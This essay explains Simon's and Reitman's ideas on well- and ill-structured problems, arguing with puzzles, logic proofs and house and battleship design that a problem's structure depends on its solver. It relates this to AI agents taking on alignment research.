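# How a problem's structure depends on its solver, and what that means for AI doing alignment research

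## Well-structured and ill-structured problems

A well-structured problem, such as a sudoku, has a definite test for solutions and a workable description of the situations and moves that lead to them. An ill-structured problem, such as designing a house, lacks some of these features. The distinction took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists and computer scientists had written the first programs that solved puzzles and proved theorems, and wanted to know how far such programs could go. Walter Reitman wrote the first long treatment of ill-structured problems, which he called "ill-defined problems". In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) added that how much structure a problem has depends partly on the solver's power.

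Companies that build advanced AI systems are handing parts of their safety research to those systems, and many problems in that research are ill-structured for the people now working on them. Whether those problems would also be ill-structured for a stronger solver depends a good deal on what "structure" means.

### A puzzle small enough to write out

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a river-crossing puzzle that AI researchers have used since the 1960s. Three missionaries and three cannibals are on the left bank of a river with a boat that holds two people and cannot cross empty. If the cannibals on either bank ever outnumber the missionaries there, they eat the missionaries. The goal is to get everyone across safely.

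In the initial state, all six people and the boat are on the left bank. In the goal state, they are all on the right. Three numbers describe any state: how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the left bank. So the start is (3, 3, 1) and the goal is (0, 0, 0). The first two numbers run from 0 to 3 and the last is 0 or 1, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 conceivable states, the count in John McCarthy's *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978). Twelve of them break the rules because cannibals outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. Another four break no rule, but no series of crossings leads to them (for instance, everyone on the left with the boat alone on the right), so 16 states remain.

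Operators are the moves that turn one state into another. Here there are five, one for each possible boatload: one missionary, two missionaries, one cannibal, two cannibals, or one of each. If two cannibals row over at the start, (3, 3, 1) becomes (3, 1, 0). The states and operators together make up a problem space, and solving the puzzle means finding a path through that space from the initial state to the goal. The shortest paths take 11 crossings. This is one of them:

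(3,3,1) → (3,1,0) → (3,2,1) → (3,0,0) → (3,1,1) → (1,1,0) → (2,2,1) → (0,2,0) → (0,3,1) → (0,1,0) → (0,2,1) → (0,0,0)

A computer needs no cleverness to find it. With so few states, McCarthy remarks, "any search will do".

The problem space is the solver's own representation, and the wording of a puzzle does not determine which one to use. If each of the six people has a name, the same puzzle has 2⁷ = 128 states, because each person and the boat can be on either bank. Saul Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968) reformulates the puzzle five times in succession, making it easier to solve each time. The wording also leaves a lot to common sense. McCarthy points out that it never mentions that boats can cross rivers, or whether there is a bridge half a mile upstream. Anyone who has turned the English sentences into triplets has already done some work and has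 assumed, without saying so, that bridges can't be used.

### Simon's six conditions

Simon thought a formal definition of "well-structured problem" impossible. He offered a list of requirements that people had proposed at one time or another, and called a problem well-structured to the extent that it meets them. In plain words:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
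2. At least one problem space has room for the initial state, the goal state, and every other state the solver might reach or consider.
3. A problem space also represents the moves. These include the legal moves from each state to the next, and any others that the solver might consider, legal or not.
4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem fits into one or more problem spaces, so that no useful idea turns up for which the representation has no place.
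5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the representation gets the effects of those actions exactly right.
6. All of this holds in practice and not just in principle. The basic steps take a practicable amount of computation, and the solver can get at the information it needs with a practicable amount of search.

The list resembles the input to the General Problem Solver, an early program by Simon and his collaborators. Before the program could start work, someone had to supply a test for the goal, terms for describing states, a set of operators, ways to detect differences between two states, and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. A problem in that form looks well-structured almost by definition, because someone has already structured it.

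Simon checked house design against the conditions himself. He mentions the missionaries puzzle only as a contrast, but the counts above are enough to fill in its column.

| Condition | Missionaries and cannibals | Designing a house |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for solutions | Met: check each crossing against the rules, and check that the last state is (0,0,0) | Not met at the outset: a budget and a number of rooms are no test of a good house |
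| 2. Space of states | Met: 32 triplets | Not met: it would have to cover geodesic domes, A-frames, marble, ice and camel hides |
| 3. Moves | Met: five boatloads in each direction, including the fatal ones | Not met: work could start from the floor plan, the facade or a list of needs |
| 4. Room for new knowledge | Met, if the solver sticks to counting | Not met: new alternatives keep breaching the boundaries |
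| 5. Effects in the world | Does not arise: there is no real river | Not met: roofs leak, doors stick, foundations settle |
| 6. Practicability | Met: a full search is quick | Not met: relevant information surfaces late, sometimes by accident |

Both columns need a qualification. Designing the house is this ill-structured only if the architect is trying to be creative. An architect who uses a standard design has a much better-structured problem. The puzzle, in turn, doesn't quite meet the criterion on new knowledge. Subtracting every triplet in the solution above from (3, 3, 1) and reversing the order gives the same path. A solver who notices this symmetry can search for half the path and derive the other half from it. But the symmetry is a property of whole paths that no single triplet can express, so the solver has to go outside the space of triplets to use it.

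Simon calls "ill-structured" a residual category, meaning a class defined by what its members lack. He compares it to UFOs, which are things in the sky that known laws and objects don't explain, and to extrasensory perception, which is communication without any evidence of a signal. It is very hard to show that such a class is empty, because each explanation makes it smaller but it remains as long as one case is unexplained.

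Ill-structured problems are a residual category, so they may have nothing in common. A problem is ill-structured if it has no agreed test for solutions, but also if it has a perfect test and nobody can predict the effects of the available moves. A better theory of the world would help with the second kind, but might do nothing for a problem whose goal is unclear. So the label is not very informative until we know which condition the problem fails to meet.

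Simon wanted to replace the residual label "ill-structured" with an account of how solvers handle such problems, and he expected the methods that worked on puzzles to work on them too. Four decades later, the psychologist Stephen Reed reviewed the intervening research in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (2015) and largely agreed with him. Reed concludes that the same principles of information processing apply to all problems, but apply differently as problems become less structured.

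### Structure is not difficulty

"Ill-structured" and "hard" mean different things, because a problem with very little structure can be easy for everyone, and one with plenty can be too hard for anyone to solve.

In formal logic, a mechanical checker can test any proposed proof, the axioms and rules of inference fix the legal moves, and each step takes little computation. Yet the space of possible proofs is so large that the theorem-proving programs of Simon's time usually failed on difficult theorems, and mathematicians can still state precise conjectures that neither they nor their machines can prove. The practicability condition doesn't exclude such cases, because it concerns only how much computation each basic step takes. Simon says explicitly that a problem can satisfy the condition and still need an immense number of steps. Some fully specified problems have no solution. If the puzzle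 had one more missionary and one more cannibal, and the boat still held only two people, there would be no way to get everyone across.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. It would be very hard to write a rule that separates buses from everything else, in every light and from every angle. Yet people answer at a glance, and they agree with each other.

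The missionaries puzzle shows that a well-structured problem can still be hard. Its possible states fit on an index card, yet people struggle to solve it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ask students to explain why in Exercise 3.11 of their AI textbook. Part of the answer may be that the sixth crossing feels like a mistake, because a missionary and a cannibal have to row back, reducing the number of people safely across from four to two.

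Difficulty reduces a problem's structure in one case, when it makes solutions hard to test. Chess is the standard example. The rules determine in principle which move is best in any position, but working it out takes far too much computation. Players and programs therefore judge moves by an approximate score, and a move that scores well can still lose the game. This is one reason Simon regarded a whole game of chess as an ill-structured problem. The proof search is difficult because it is long, but its test for solutions is still reliable.

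The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, also writing in 1973, called chess a "tame" problem. They were interested in the opposite kind, "wicked" problems, which are questions of social policy with no definitive formulation and no clear end point. Solutions to these problems are better or worse rather than true or false, and every attempt has consequences that can't be undone. Much of the difficulty comes from the people affected, who want different things and so disagree about what the problem is.

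### Alignment research, and crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people intend and to find out whether they do. Here, "AI researcher" means an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets research, not a human who studies AI. The idea of giving alignment work to such agents is several years old. In the 2023 AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, who then co-led alignment work at OpenAI, described a plan to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. This researcher would take over as many of the team's tasks as possible, then work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

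Some of this has happened. Leike later moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he reports that the company's model Claude now writes almost all of the research code there, runs standard experimental workflows mostly on its own, and does most of the work of reading transcripts for bad behaviour. This is a developer's account of its own product, but the tasks are specific and rather mundane, and the claims are all plausible.

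People who plan this kind of automation usually talk about crisp and fuzzy tasks rather than use Simon's terms. Bowkis and colleagues take the distinction from a 2024 essay by Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for evaluation, so one can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as drawing conclusions from a research paper, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. Crisp and fuzzy are the ends of a spectrum, much like Simon's well-structured and ill-structured.

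This vocabulary is narrower than Simon's six conditions because it covers only the test for solutions. A task can therefore be crisp and still be ill-structured in other ways, as when proving a theorem needs an idea that the solver's representation can't express. The newer labels also add a second party. Simon's conditions concern a problem and its solver, while expert agreement depends on the people who judge the answer, who need not be the ones who produced it. This addition is useful when AI agents do the research and humans have to decide whether to trust it. How well someone else can check an answer is also separate from how hard it was to find, since a machine may need only a few seconds to check a proof that took years of work.

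The definition of "fuzzy" conflates the lack of a stated criterion with the lack of agreement. The bus example has no stated criterion, but people hardly disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues separate such harmless cases from "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Leike calls automated alignment research as a whole "a hard fuzzy task". But whether a task is fuzzy, or a problem ill-structured, depends partly on who is solving it and who is judging the answer. What counts as a practicable amount of computation depends, as Simon puts it, on the power "(and patience)" of the solver, and what experts agree on depends on who the experts are. The human researchers now working on an alignment question have one representation of it, an AI researcher might have another, and the people who must approve the answer might share neither. Calling such a question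 ill-structured is therefore ambiguous unless we specify for whom.

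## Simon and Reitman's case that structure depends on the solver

Walter Reitman included "for whom" in his definition of a well-defined problem, an idea he came to by studying how people write music. Around 1960, he and Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud at the piano while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up the same short theme one after another. The transcript ran to 150 pages, according to *On fugues and functionalism*, a historical account of the project. Reitman searched it for ideas for Argus, a computer model of human thinking that he meant to complement the General Problem Solver.

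### Open constraints

Reitman used "constraint" for anything that helps to define a problem, and he noticed that the composer started with very few. The main one was that the piece had to be a fugue. He called this an open constraint, meaning a requirement that the problem as given leaves partly unspecified. It rules out a waltz but leaves the composer to decide the theme, the key and the length.

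Reitman compared this process to grammar. A sentence breaks down into a subject and a predicate, and the subject may break down into an article and a noun phrase. A fugue breaks down into exposition, development and conclusion, the exposition into thematic material and countermaterial, and the thematic material into a motive and its development. At each stage the composer has something more definite to work on, and each choice restricts what can come next. In a passage that Simon quotes, Reitman describes these later constraints as "generated from one transformation of the problem to the next". They come from the composer's training and taste, so two composers who start from the same instruction will probably be working on rather different problems within an hour.

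In 1961 Marvin Minsky, drawing on John McCarthy, called a problem well-defined if there is a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. Aleven, Ashley and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Ill-Defined Domains* (2006), trace most later definitions to this one. Minsky's definition doesn't mention a solver, but Reitman's, in *Cognition and Thought* (1965), refers to a community of solvers. A problem is well-defined for a community to the extent that its members agree on what the problem's terms refer to, which operations it permits, and what results those operations have. If their answers vary widely, the problem is ill-defined for that community.

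So "write a fugue" might be fairly well-defined among students at one conservatory who have all learned the same rules, but ill-defined among composers in general. This has the advantage that one can measure how well-defined a problem is by giving it to fifty people and comparing their interpretations.

The drawback of Reitman's definition is that people can agree and be wrong. Physicians once broadly agreed on when to bleed a patient, how to do it and what good it would do, so by this definition they had a well-defined problem, although they were mistaken about the effects of their main operation. We also learn little about a problem from agreement among members of a community who are too much alike. A thousand identical copies of a deterministic program would agree about everything, whatever the problem. Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy also depends on agreement, but among those who judge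 an answer rather than those who look for one.

### Weak methods

Allen Newell, one of the creators of the General Problem Solver, published a paper on ill-structured problems in 1969. According to Aleven and colleagues, he asked why the same domain might look ill-defined to one solver and well-defined to another. In Simon's summary, Newell answered that ill-structured problems are those for which only weak methods are available. A weak method is a very general one, such as proposing candidates and testing them. Because it assumes very little about the problem, it can be used on almost any problem, but it is often slow and may fail. A strong method uses the particular features of one kind of problem.

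Someone who knows the quadratic formula can write down the positive solution of x² − x − 1 = 0, which is (1 + √5)/2, in one line. Someone who doesn't can still try numbers. When x is 1, the left side is −1, which is too low. When x is 2, it is 1, which is too high. Trying 1.6 gives −0.04, and 1.62 gives a little over 0.004. Guesses like these get closer to the solution but never reach it, because it has infinitely many decimal places.

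Newell's definition makes structure depend on the solver, since different solvers know different methods. But it also makes structure hard to distinguish from difficulty. Both people in the example can test a candidate by substituting it into the equation, and they differ only in how they find one. On this account, a precise mathematical conjecture that nobody knows how to approach would be ill-structured for everyone, even though a machine could check any proposed proof. Simon left Newell's criterion out of his own account because he wanted to describe ill-structured problems first and then find out whether the methods that work on them are weak or strong.

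### Simon's argument

Simon starts his argument with the six conditions for a well-structured problem. Most of them refer to a solver, so together they relate a type of problem to the abilities of a particular person or machine, even when nobody specifies which one.

Whether a computation is practicable depends on the solver. Suppose a test for some logical formula requires checking every combination of true and false for 30 statements, which is 2³⁰ combinations, or just over a billion. A laptop can do this within minutes, but a person who checked one combination per second, without sleeping, would need 34 years. The test is equally definite and mechanical in both cases, but it meets the conditions only for the owner of the laptop.

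Simon argues that neither theorem proving nor chess is well-structured for the solvers that actually exist. He examines these two because people would be most likely to offer them as examples of problems that are well-structured for any solver.

In formal logic, a natural problem space contains all the well-formed formulas, meaning the strings of symbols that the logic's grammar allows, and the moves are the legal inferences. A working logician does many things that this space leaves out. She might work backwards from a formula she hasn't proved, which is not a legal inference. She might also borrow the plan of a similar proof, or reason about the logic from outside it. None of this requires human intuition, since by 1973 some programs could reason about a logic in this way and others could use analogies.

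We could enlarge the problem space to include these resources, but we would have to list them in advance. If a new one occurs to the solver halfway through, the list was incomplete and the condition about new knowledge fails. People sometimes said that the theorem-proving programs of the time lacked ingenuity. Simon replies that ingenuity, "whatever it is", generally involves violating this condition. He concludes that finding proofs in formal logic is "not, for all problem solvers, well structured". The argument applies even to logics in which a mechanical procedure could in principle settle every question, because the procedure may take too long. It therefore doesn't rely on theorems about undecidable questions.

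Simon points out that a chess program judging moves by an approximate score is playing a second game, approximate chess, in which "winning" means finding the move with the highest score. Approximate chess is well-structured, but a program can play it perfectly and still lose the real game, because its opponent is playing real chess and may reply with a move the program didn't expect. The program can't take its own move back, so it has to work out what problem it now faces. Choosing a single move may therefore be a well-structured problem even though the whole game isn't.

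The rules of chess are the same for every solver. If the game would be well-structured for a solver with unlimited computing power but is ill-structured for us, the rules alone can't determine how structured it is.

### One theorem and two solvers

Simon lists the truth table among the outside resources that a logician might bring in. A small theorem shows how much difference the truth table makes. Peirce's law, named after the logician Charles Sanders Peirce, is the formula ((p→q)→p)→p, where p and q stand for any two statements and the arrow means "if … then". In words, if p follows from "p implies q", then p is true, which few people find obvious.

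The first solver knows about truth tables. She knows that an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, and she fills in the four possible cases from left to right.

| p | q | p→q | (p→q)→p | ((p→q)→p)→p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

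The last column is true in every row, so the law holds. She needed no insight, and she knew before starting that she would finish after four rows.

The second solver has never heard of truth tables. He has three axioms, in which A, B and C stand for any formulas and ¬ means "not":

- A→(B→A)
- (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C))
- (¬A→¬B)→(B→A)

He also has one rule, which lets him infer B once he has both A and A→B. Each axiom has infinitely many instances, and he has to guess which ones will help. One route to the theorem goes like this:

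1. ¬p→(¬q→¬p), an instance of the first axiom
2. (¬q→¬p)→(p→q), an instance of the third
3. ¬p→(p→q), from lines 1 and 2
4. ((p→q)→p)→(¬p→p), from line 3 and the first two axioms
5. (¬p→p)→p, from all three axioms
6. ((p→q)→p)→p, from lines 4 and 5

A false statement implies anything, so if p is false, then p implies q. If p follows from "p implies q", then p follows from its own falsity, so p must be true. The last four lines each skip steps. Written in full, the proof has 47 lines.

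Peirce's law contains no negation sign, but every proof of it from these axioms does, because the first two axioms aren't enough to prove it and the third contains negation signs. So if the second solver searches only among formulas built from p, q and arrows, he will never find a proof, however fast his computer is. He needs to think of using a symbol that isn't in the formula he is trying to prove.

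Whether both of them have solved the same problem depends on what was asked. If the question was whether the formula is always true, the truth table is a complete answer. If a logic teacher asked for a derivation from the axioms, the table isn't an answer, but it guarantees that a derivation exists, because in this logic every formula that is true in all rows has one. László Kalmár gave a recipe for converting such a table into a derivation. A solver who knows the recipe has a well-structured problem in either case, while one who doesn't has an open-ended search if the teacher insists on a derivation.

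### The idealized problem and the actual one

Simon argues that chess and logic seem obviously well-structured because people confuse an idealized problem, which they imagine giving to a solver of unlimited power, with the actual problem that faces a limited one. He calls the definiteness of problems "largely an illusion". Chess would be about as well-structured as noughts and crosses for a solver of unlimited power, but every real player is limited.

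Reed's discussion of checkers comes close to this confusion. In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced a program that would never lose a game. The proof took hundreds of computers nearly two decades, because the pieces can be arranged in about 500 billion billion ways. Reed still classes checkers as well-structured, because the legal moves and the end of the game are clear. He is right about the rules, but before 2007 nobody could prove that either player could avoid losing from the opening position, and someone without Schaeffer's results still has to rely on judgment, like a chess player.

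The confusion leads to mistakes in both directions. One is to conclude that no test can exist because none exists today, which treats a fact about present solvers as a fact about the problem. Until chemists developed reliable tests for arsenic in the 19th century, physicians often had only their opinions about whether someone had died of poisoning, but the question was not by nature a matter of opinion. The opposite mistake is to assume that a missing test will eventually be found. There is no test for the best possible house, for example, and advances in chemistry won't provide one.

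The other mistake is to conclude that a problem was well-structured all along because someone solved a formalized version of it. Someone had to formalize it first. Simon says, admitting to a slight exaggeration, that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones "that have been formalized for problem solvers". The formalized version may also be a different problem from the original. A program that finds the highest-scoring move has solved approximate chess, but that move may not be a good one in real chess.

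Simon grants that much of the effort in problem solving goes into supplying structure, but a problem can still take work after it has been formalized. Newell and Simon argued that if formalizing were the only real work, a person given several puzzles of the same kind in a row would find only the first one a problem, because the structure would already be in place for the rest. In practice, people who have already solved one sudoku can still struggle with the next.

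### Goel's objection

Goel (1992) argues in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* that puzzles and design problems differ as tasks, whoever works on them. The arguments above might suggest instead that they differ only in what their solvers know and how fast they can compute.

His main point is that the rules of a game are constitutive, whereas most constraints outside games are social, economic or cultural, and people can negotiate them. Someone who breaks a constitutive rule, for example by moving a rook diagonally in chess, is no longer playing the game. But an architect may persuade a client to renovate her old house instead of building a new one, or even to live in a tree in the local park, and still be designing. The laws of nature aren't negotiable, but they leave most of a design open.

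Goel adds that design problems have better and worse answers but no right ones, that errors can cost money and kill people, and that designers get no immediate feedback from the world. None of this depends on the designer's ability; an architect's client can change her mind however skilled the architect is.

This objection fits Simon's own thinking. Dorst writes in *The Problem of Design Problems* (2003) that, in Newell and Simon's theory of problem solving, the task environment (the situation outside the solver) determines which problem spaces are possible. If two environments differ as much as Goel thinks, their problem spaces should differ too.

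To find out whether they do, Goel compared transcripts of people thinking aloud. Professional designers had two to three hours to work from a one-page brief. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a machine for it, and an instructional designer planned a course package on a piece of software. For comparison, Goel used older transcripts of two undergraduates solving this puzzle:

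DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Each letter stands for a digit, and D is 5. (The solution is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.)

Explicit deduction produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle transcripts but only 1.3% of those in the design transcripts. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts, such as the roof, the doors and the flow of traffic, and attended to about 7% of the 1,122 possible connections between them. One of the students divided the puzzle into its six columns and made 6 of the 30 possible connections, or 20%. According to Goel, the difference arises because a digit carried from one column always affects the next, so puzzle solvers have to take account of it, while designers have a good deal of freedom to decide which connections matter.

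The designers also sometimes tried to change the problem by adjusting the requirements to fit something they already knew how to do, whereas a student who proposed a different value for D would no longer be doing the puzzle.

This sample is small, and the designers were experts while the puzzle solvers were undergraduates, so the task and the type of solver changed together. Giving the same task to different people would better isolate the solver's contribution. Reed describes a 1978 study that did this with three experienced programmers, who had to design a program for indexing the terms in a book. They differed in how much they knew about this sort of task. One could form a plan, another had to keep going back to correct deficiencies, and the third retrieved most of the design from memory and had much less planning to do. This sample is also small, but the programmers had to supply different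 amounts of structure for the same task.

Still, expertise is unlikely to explain most of the gap that Goel found. A professional architect who tried DONALD + GERALD would also have to make deductions, because there is hardly any other way to solve it. I think the task explains a large part of the gap.

Reed agrees with Simon that the same principles apply to all problems, but this doesn't really answer Goel. It is a claim about how solvers think, and people could use the same processes on two different kinds of task.

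### A relation with four places

Goel's argument does establish that Simon's relation between a problem and a solver's power leaves out whoever decides what counts as a solution. The designers in Goel's study decided they were finished based on personal preference, professional standards and what they thought the client expected. These criteria differ from one designer to another, but they aren't a matter of knowledge or speed.

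So a claim about how well-structured a problem is for a solver should specify four things: the problem as given, the solver's knowledge, the solver's computing power, and the criterion of whoever decides what counts as a solution. Any of these can change while the other three stay the same.

| What changes | Example | Effect on structure |
|---|---|---|
| The problem as given | The client asks for a standard house instead of an original one | The architect can start from a complete plan |
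| The solver's knowledge | The second logician learns about truth tables | Four rows settle whether Peirce's law is true |
| The solver's computing power | A laptop replaces pencil and paper for a table with 30 statements | The test becomes practicable |
| Who sets the criterion | A teacher who wants a derivation replaces one who wants to know if the law is true | The table no longer counts as an answer |

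Writing the relation out like this helps separate things that a single label groups together. *Concepts, structures, and goals*, a 2009 paper on AI in education, calls a problem ill-defined when essential concepts, relations or criteria are underspecified, open-textured or intractable, so that the solver has to recharacterize them. (An open-textured concept, such as "vehicle" in a law, has no fixed boundary.) A faster computer might be enough to solve an intractable problem, but if the criterion is underspecified, someone has to decide what they want, and more computing power can't replace that decision.

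Dorst raises a difficulty about the first item on the list. He thinks "the design problem" doesn't really exist as an objective entity, because designers discover part of it as they work and have to make the rest. If so, two architects never face the same problem, and it makes no sense to ask which of them it is better structured for. We can avoid this difficulty by identifying the problem by what both architects receive, such as the one-page brief for the post office. What each architect makes of the brief then counts as part of the solver.

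Dorst also divides a typical design problem into three parts. Hard requirements fix the first, and the designer has to find out what they are. The second depends on interpretation, which gets settled only as the designer makes proposals. Dependence on the solver goes furthest in the third, where designers are largely free to follow their own taste and also set the criteria by which others should judge the result. The composer at the piano was in a similar position and could close an open constraint just by choosing a theme.

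An architect can't close the client's constraints in this way. More knowledge will help him guess what she would accept, and a faster computer will let him show her more options, but she can reject all of them. He could also get a better-structured problem by persuading her to want something else. If he talks her into the tree in the park, his job will be much simpler, but he won't have designed the house she asked for.

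## How knowledge and computing power give a problem structure

The client makes the final decisions about her house but specifies very little of it. She tells the architect her budget and either the size of her family or the number of rooms she needs, but doesn't mention roof trusses or wiring. Simon says the architect will multiply the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. Most of the requirements on the finished plan come from the architect's memory and reference books, and Simon describes step by step how they become part of the problem.

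### From a vague goal to a furnace

Designing a house reminds the architect of things he must settle early, such as the style, the number of storeys, the type of frame and the features of the lot. Simon uses the term "evocation" for this process, in which some feature of the current problem brings relevant information out of long-term memory. The architect also recalls a rough order of work. He never needs a complete procedure, because each thing he settles can remind him of the next. Simon suggests that a computer could do the same with "productions", rules that link a condition to an action.

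The house then breaks down into a floor plan and a structure, much as Reitman's fugue broke down into parts. The structure divides into support, roofing, sheathing (the outer skin) and utilities; the utilities divide into plumbing, heating and electricity. Each part brings its own requirements to mind. When the architect gets to the heating, he remembers or looks up that it should keep the house at 70°F, that the coldest expected weather is −5°F, and that each square foot of sheathing loses k BTU of heat per hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside. He also thinks of several fuels and several ways to carry the heat around the house.

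Simon leaves k as a symbol and doesn't do the calculation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that k is 0.1 and that the house has 3,000 square feet of outer wall. If we ignore the roof, the floor and the draughts, the heat loss on the coldest night is

3,000 × 0.1 × (70 − (−5)) = 22,500 BTU per hour.

So a furnace that delivers 30,000 BTU per hour is big enough and one that delivers 20,000 isn't. The architect started with a client who wanted a nice house, and he now has a definite test, a short list of candidates and a formula that predicts how each will perform. Choosing the furnace has become a well-structured problem, at least while the walls stay the same.

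The architect used two kinds of knowledge to do this. The weather figure comes from local records and k is a property of the material, so someone who got either wrong would choose the wrong furnace. The 70° is a convention about comfort, which a client who likes a cold house can reject. Because all three numbers go into the formula in the same way, it is easy to forget that the 70° was a default the architect adopted for the client.

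### Noticing

Simon sums up the process in a flow diagram with five parts. One is the immediate problem space, which contains the current goals, constraints and specifications, along with ways to generate alternatives. The second is a problem solver, something like the General Problem Solver, which works on the contents of that space. The other three are long-term memory, the external environment, and a "noticing and evoking mechanism" that connects them to the problem space. When this mechanism detects a familiar feature in the problem space, or in a drawing or a model, it retrieves information about that feature from memory and uses it to add to the problem space or replace something there. It can also interrupt the problem solver. An architect comparing furnaces might see on his drawing that the chimney runs through a bedroom, which changes the problem he has to solve.

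Simon argues that collecting everything relevant at the start would not give the architect a problem that stays fixed, because a solver of this kind works serially, on a few pieces of information at a time. Even if the architect copied out everything he knows about houses before he began, he would still have to find the right item whenever he needed it. To an observer, his shifts of attention would look just like changes to the problem.

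What a solver finds in its environment can also change the problem. A robot crossing a real room plans with an internal map that omits most of the room's detail, and it predicts the effects of its own movements imperfectly. Each time it finds an obstacle that wasn't on the map, it can correct the map and plan again. According to Simon, the robot then faces a well-structured problem at every moment, but the problem keeps changing.

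Simon's account was a sketch, but later researchers built something close to it. *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992) reports on a project that recorded ten professional designers of training courses as they planned lessons on a word processor. The researchers then simulated one of the designers in Soar, a general problem-solving program. When the simulation lacks the knowledge to carry out a step directly, it reaches an impasse and opens a smaller problem space for that step. It has about 300 rules and finishes the task in 1,050 cycles. If a cycle corresponds to about ten seconds of human thought, that comes to roughly the three hours the designer took. This is decent evidence that a mechanism like Simon's can do a design task once it has the designer's knowledge, but weaker evidence that people work this way, because the researchers built the simulation to match one person's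 transcript.

Pirolli also describes an experiment by Goel in which industrial and graphic designers who could sketch freehand came up with more alternatives than those who had to use precise, drafting-style diagrams. A designer might draw a light bulb, see that it also looks like a human head, and get a new idea, in which case the noticing mechanism is working on the solver's own output.

### Fourteen departments and a battleship

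To show that this is realistic, Simon quotes a 1923 account by Sir Oswyn Murray of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his assistant begin with general features, such as speed, guns, armour and range. The Director of Naval Construction draws up alternative schemes, with estimates of size and cost, and the Sea Lords settle on the general design. His staff then work out the approximate shape of the hull. The Engineer-in-Chief agrees on the positions of the shafts, propellers and funnels, while the Director of Naval Ordnance places the guns and magazines. Specialists in torpedoes and electrical machinery join next, followed by those responsible for the ship's boats, anchors, wireless and navigation. About fourteen departments help settle the final details.

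In this case the long-term memory is spread across several departments. The naval constructors need to know only enough about torpedoes to leave a plausible amount of space and to call in the right people at the right stage. They don't need to know how to lay out a torpedo room. Calling in those people serves the same purpose as evocation in the architect's head. Each department receives the overall specifications and a fairly well-structured job, though Simon adds that the bigger jobs may be ill-structured until someone divides them further.

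The Admiralty's procedure is more careful than the architect's in that it has a stage for resolving conflicts. Its fourteen departments form 91 pairs, and any pair might want the same space, weight or money. Murray says that late in the process it generally becomes clear that requirements overlap and that the ship can't have the best of everything within the limits set. Participants in round-table conferences then look for the compromises that least reduce the ship's value. The engineers can say how much speed the ship would lose with a heavier turret, and the ordnance department can say how much firepower it would gain. But neither department's expertise is enough to determine how much speed the extra firepower is worth. The participants have to decide that together, and the finished design still goes to the Board for approval.

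### In the small and in the large

Simon describes such problems as well-structured "in the small" and ill-structured "in the large". At any moment the solver has a definite task with a usable test, but the tasks and tests keep changing over the project, and nobody could have listed them at the outset. He makes the same distinction between a single chess move and a whole game. He says each small phase of designing the battleship appears quite well-structured, although the overall process meets none of his conditions for a well-structured problem.

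The trouble with working in the small is that the parts affect each other. Suppose the architect has installed the 30,000 BTU furnace in his plan, and the client then asks for a better view. He replaces 400 square feet of wall with a single pane of glass that loses heat ten times as fast, so that its coefficient is 1.0. The heat loss is now

(2,600 × 0.1 × 75) + (400 × 1.0 × 75) = 49,500 BTU per hour,

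and the furnace is much too small. It passed its test when he chose it, and the window passed its own test, since the view is excellent. If nothing reminds him to redo the heating calculation, the client will find out in January.

Simon thinks such side effects accompany every design process of this complexity. A finished plan may satisfy all the requirements that come to mind when someone checks it, but violate others that it met months earlier. Some requirements never come to mind. The architect can therefore solve each of a long series of well-structured problems correctly and still end up with a bad house, without knowing that anything is wrong.

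Part of an architect's training is meant to prevent this. Architects learn to divide the work into parts that are as self-contained as possible, and to fix some things early, such as the style, so that they constrain all the parts. This helps, but it also makes the result depend on the order of work. An architect who starts with the facade will end up with a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms, even if neither decided on a style.

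Pirolli's project found that designers take some care over these connections. It describes their plans as "leaky modules" because a designer working on one part makes assumptions about a neighbouring part, or stops to look at it. Designers also avoid committing fully to early decisions. But they can't follow up every connection. The architect of the Berkeley post office ignored most of them, so he had to judge which were safe to ignore. That judgement is itself an ill-structured problem, and expertise probably helps more with it than with the heating calculation, which anyone can do with a handbook.

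### What experts have that novices lack

If knowledge gives a problem structure, then experts and novices should see different structures in the same problem. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) tested this with 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook. They asked eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group the problems by how they would solve them. The participants had no pencils, so they could not work out the solutions.

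The novices sorted the problems by what they were about. All eight paired two problems involving rotating discs, and seven paired two involving blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students sorted by the law that governs the solution. Six of the eight paired two problems that look nothing alike but both depend on the conservation of energy. Of the 20 categories that more than one person in a group used, only five appeared in both groups.

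In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Some differed only in the question at the end. A novice who had taken one course in mechanics grouped the problems entirely by surface features. A physics professor disagreed with the researchers' classification on one problem, and a graduate student on four.

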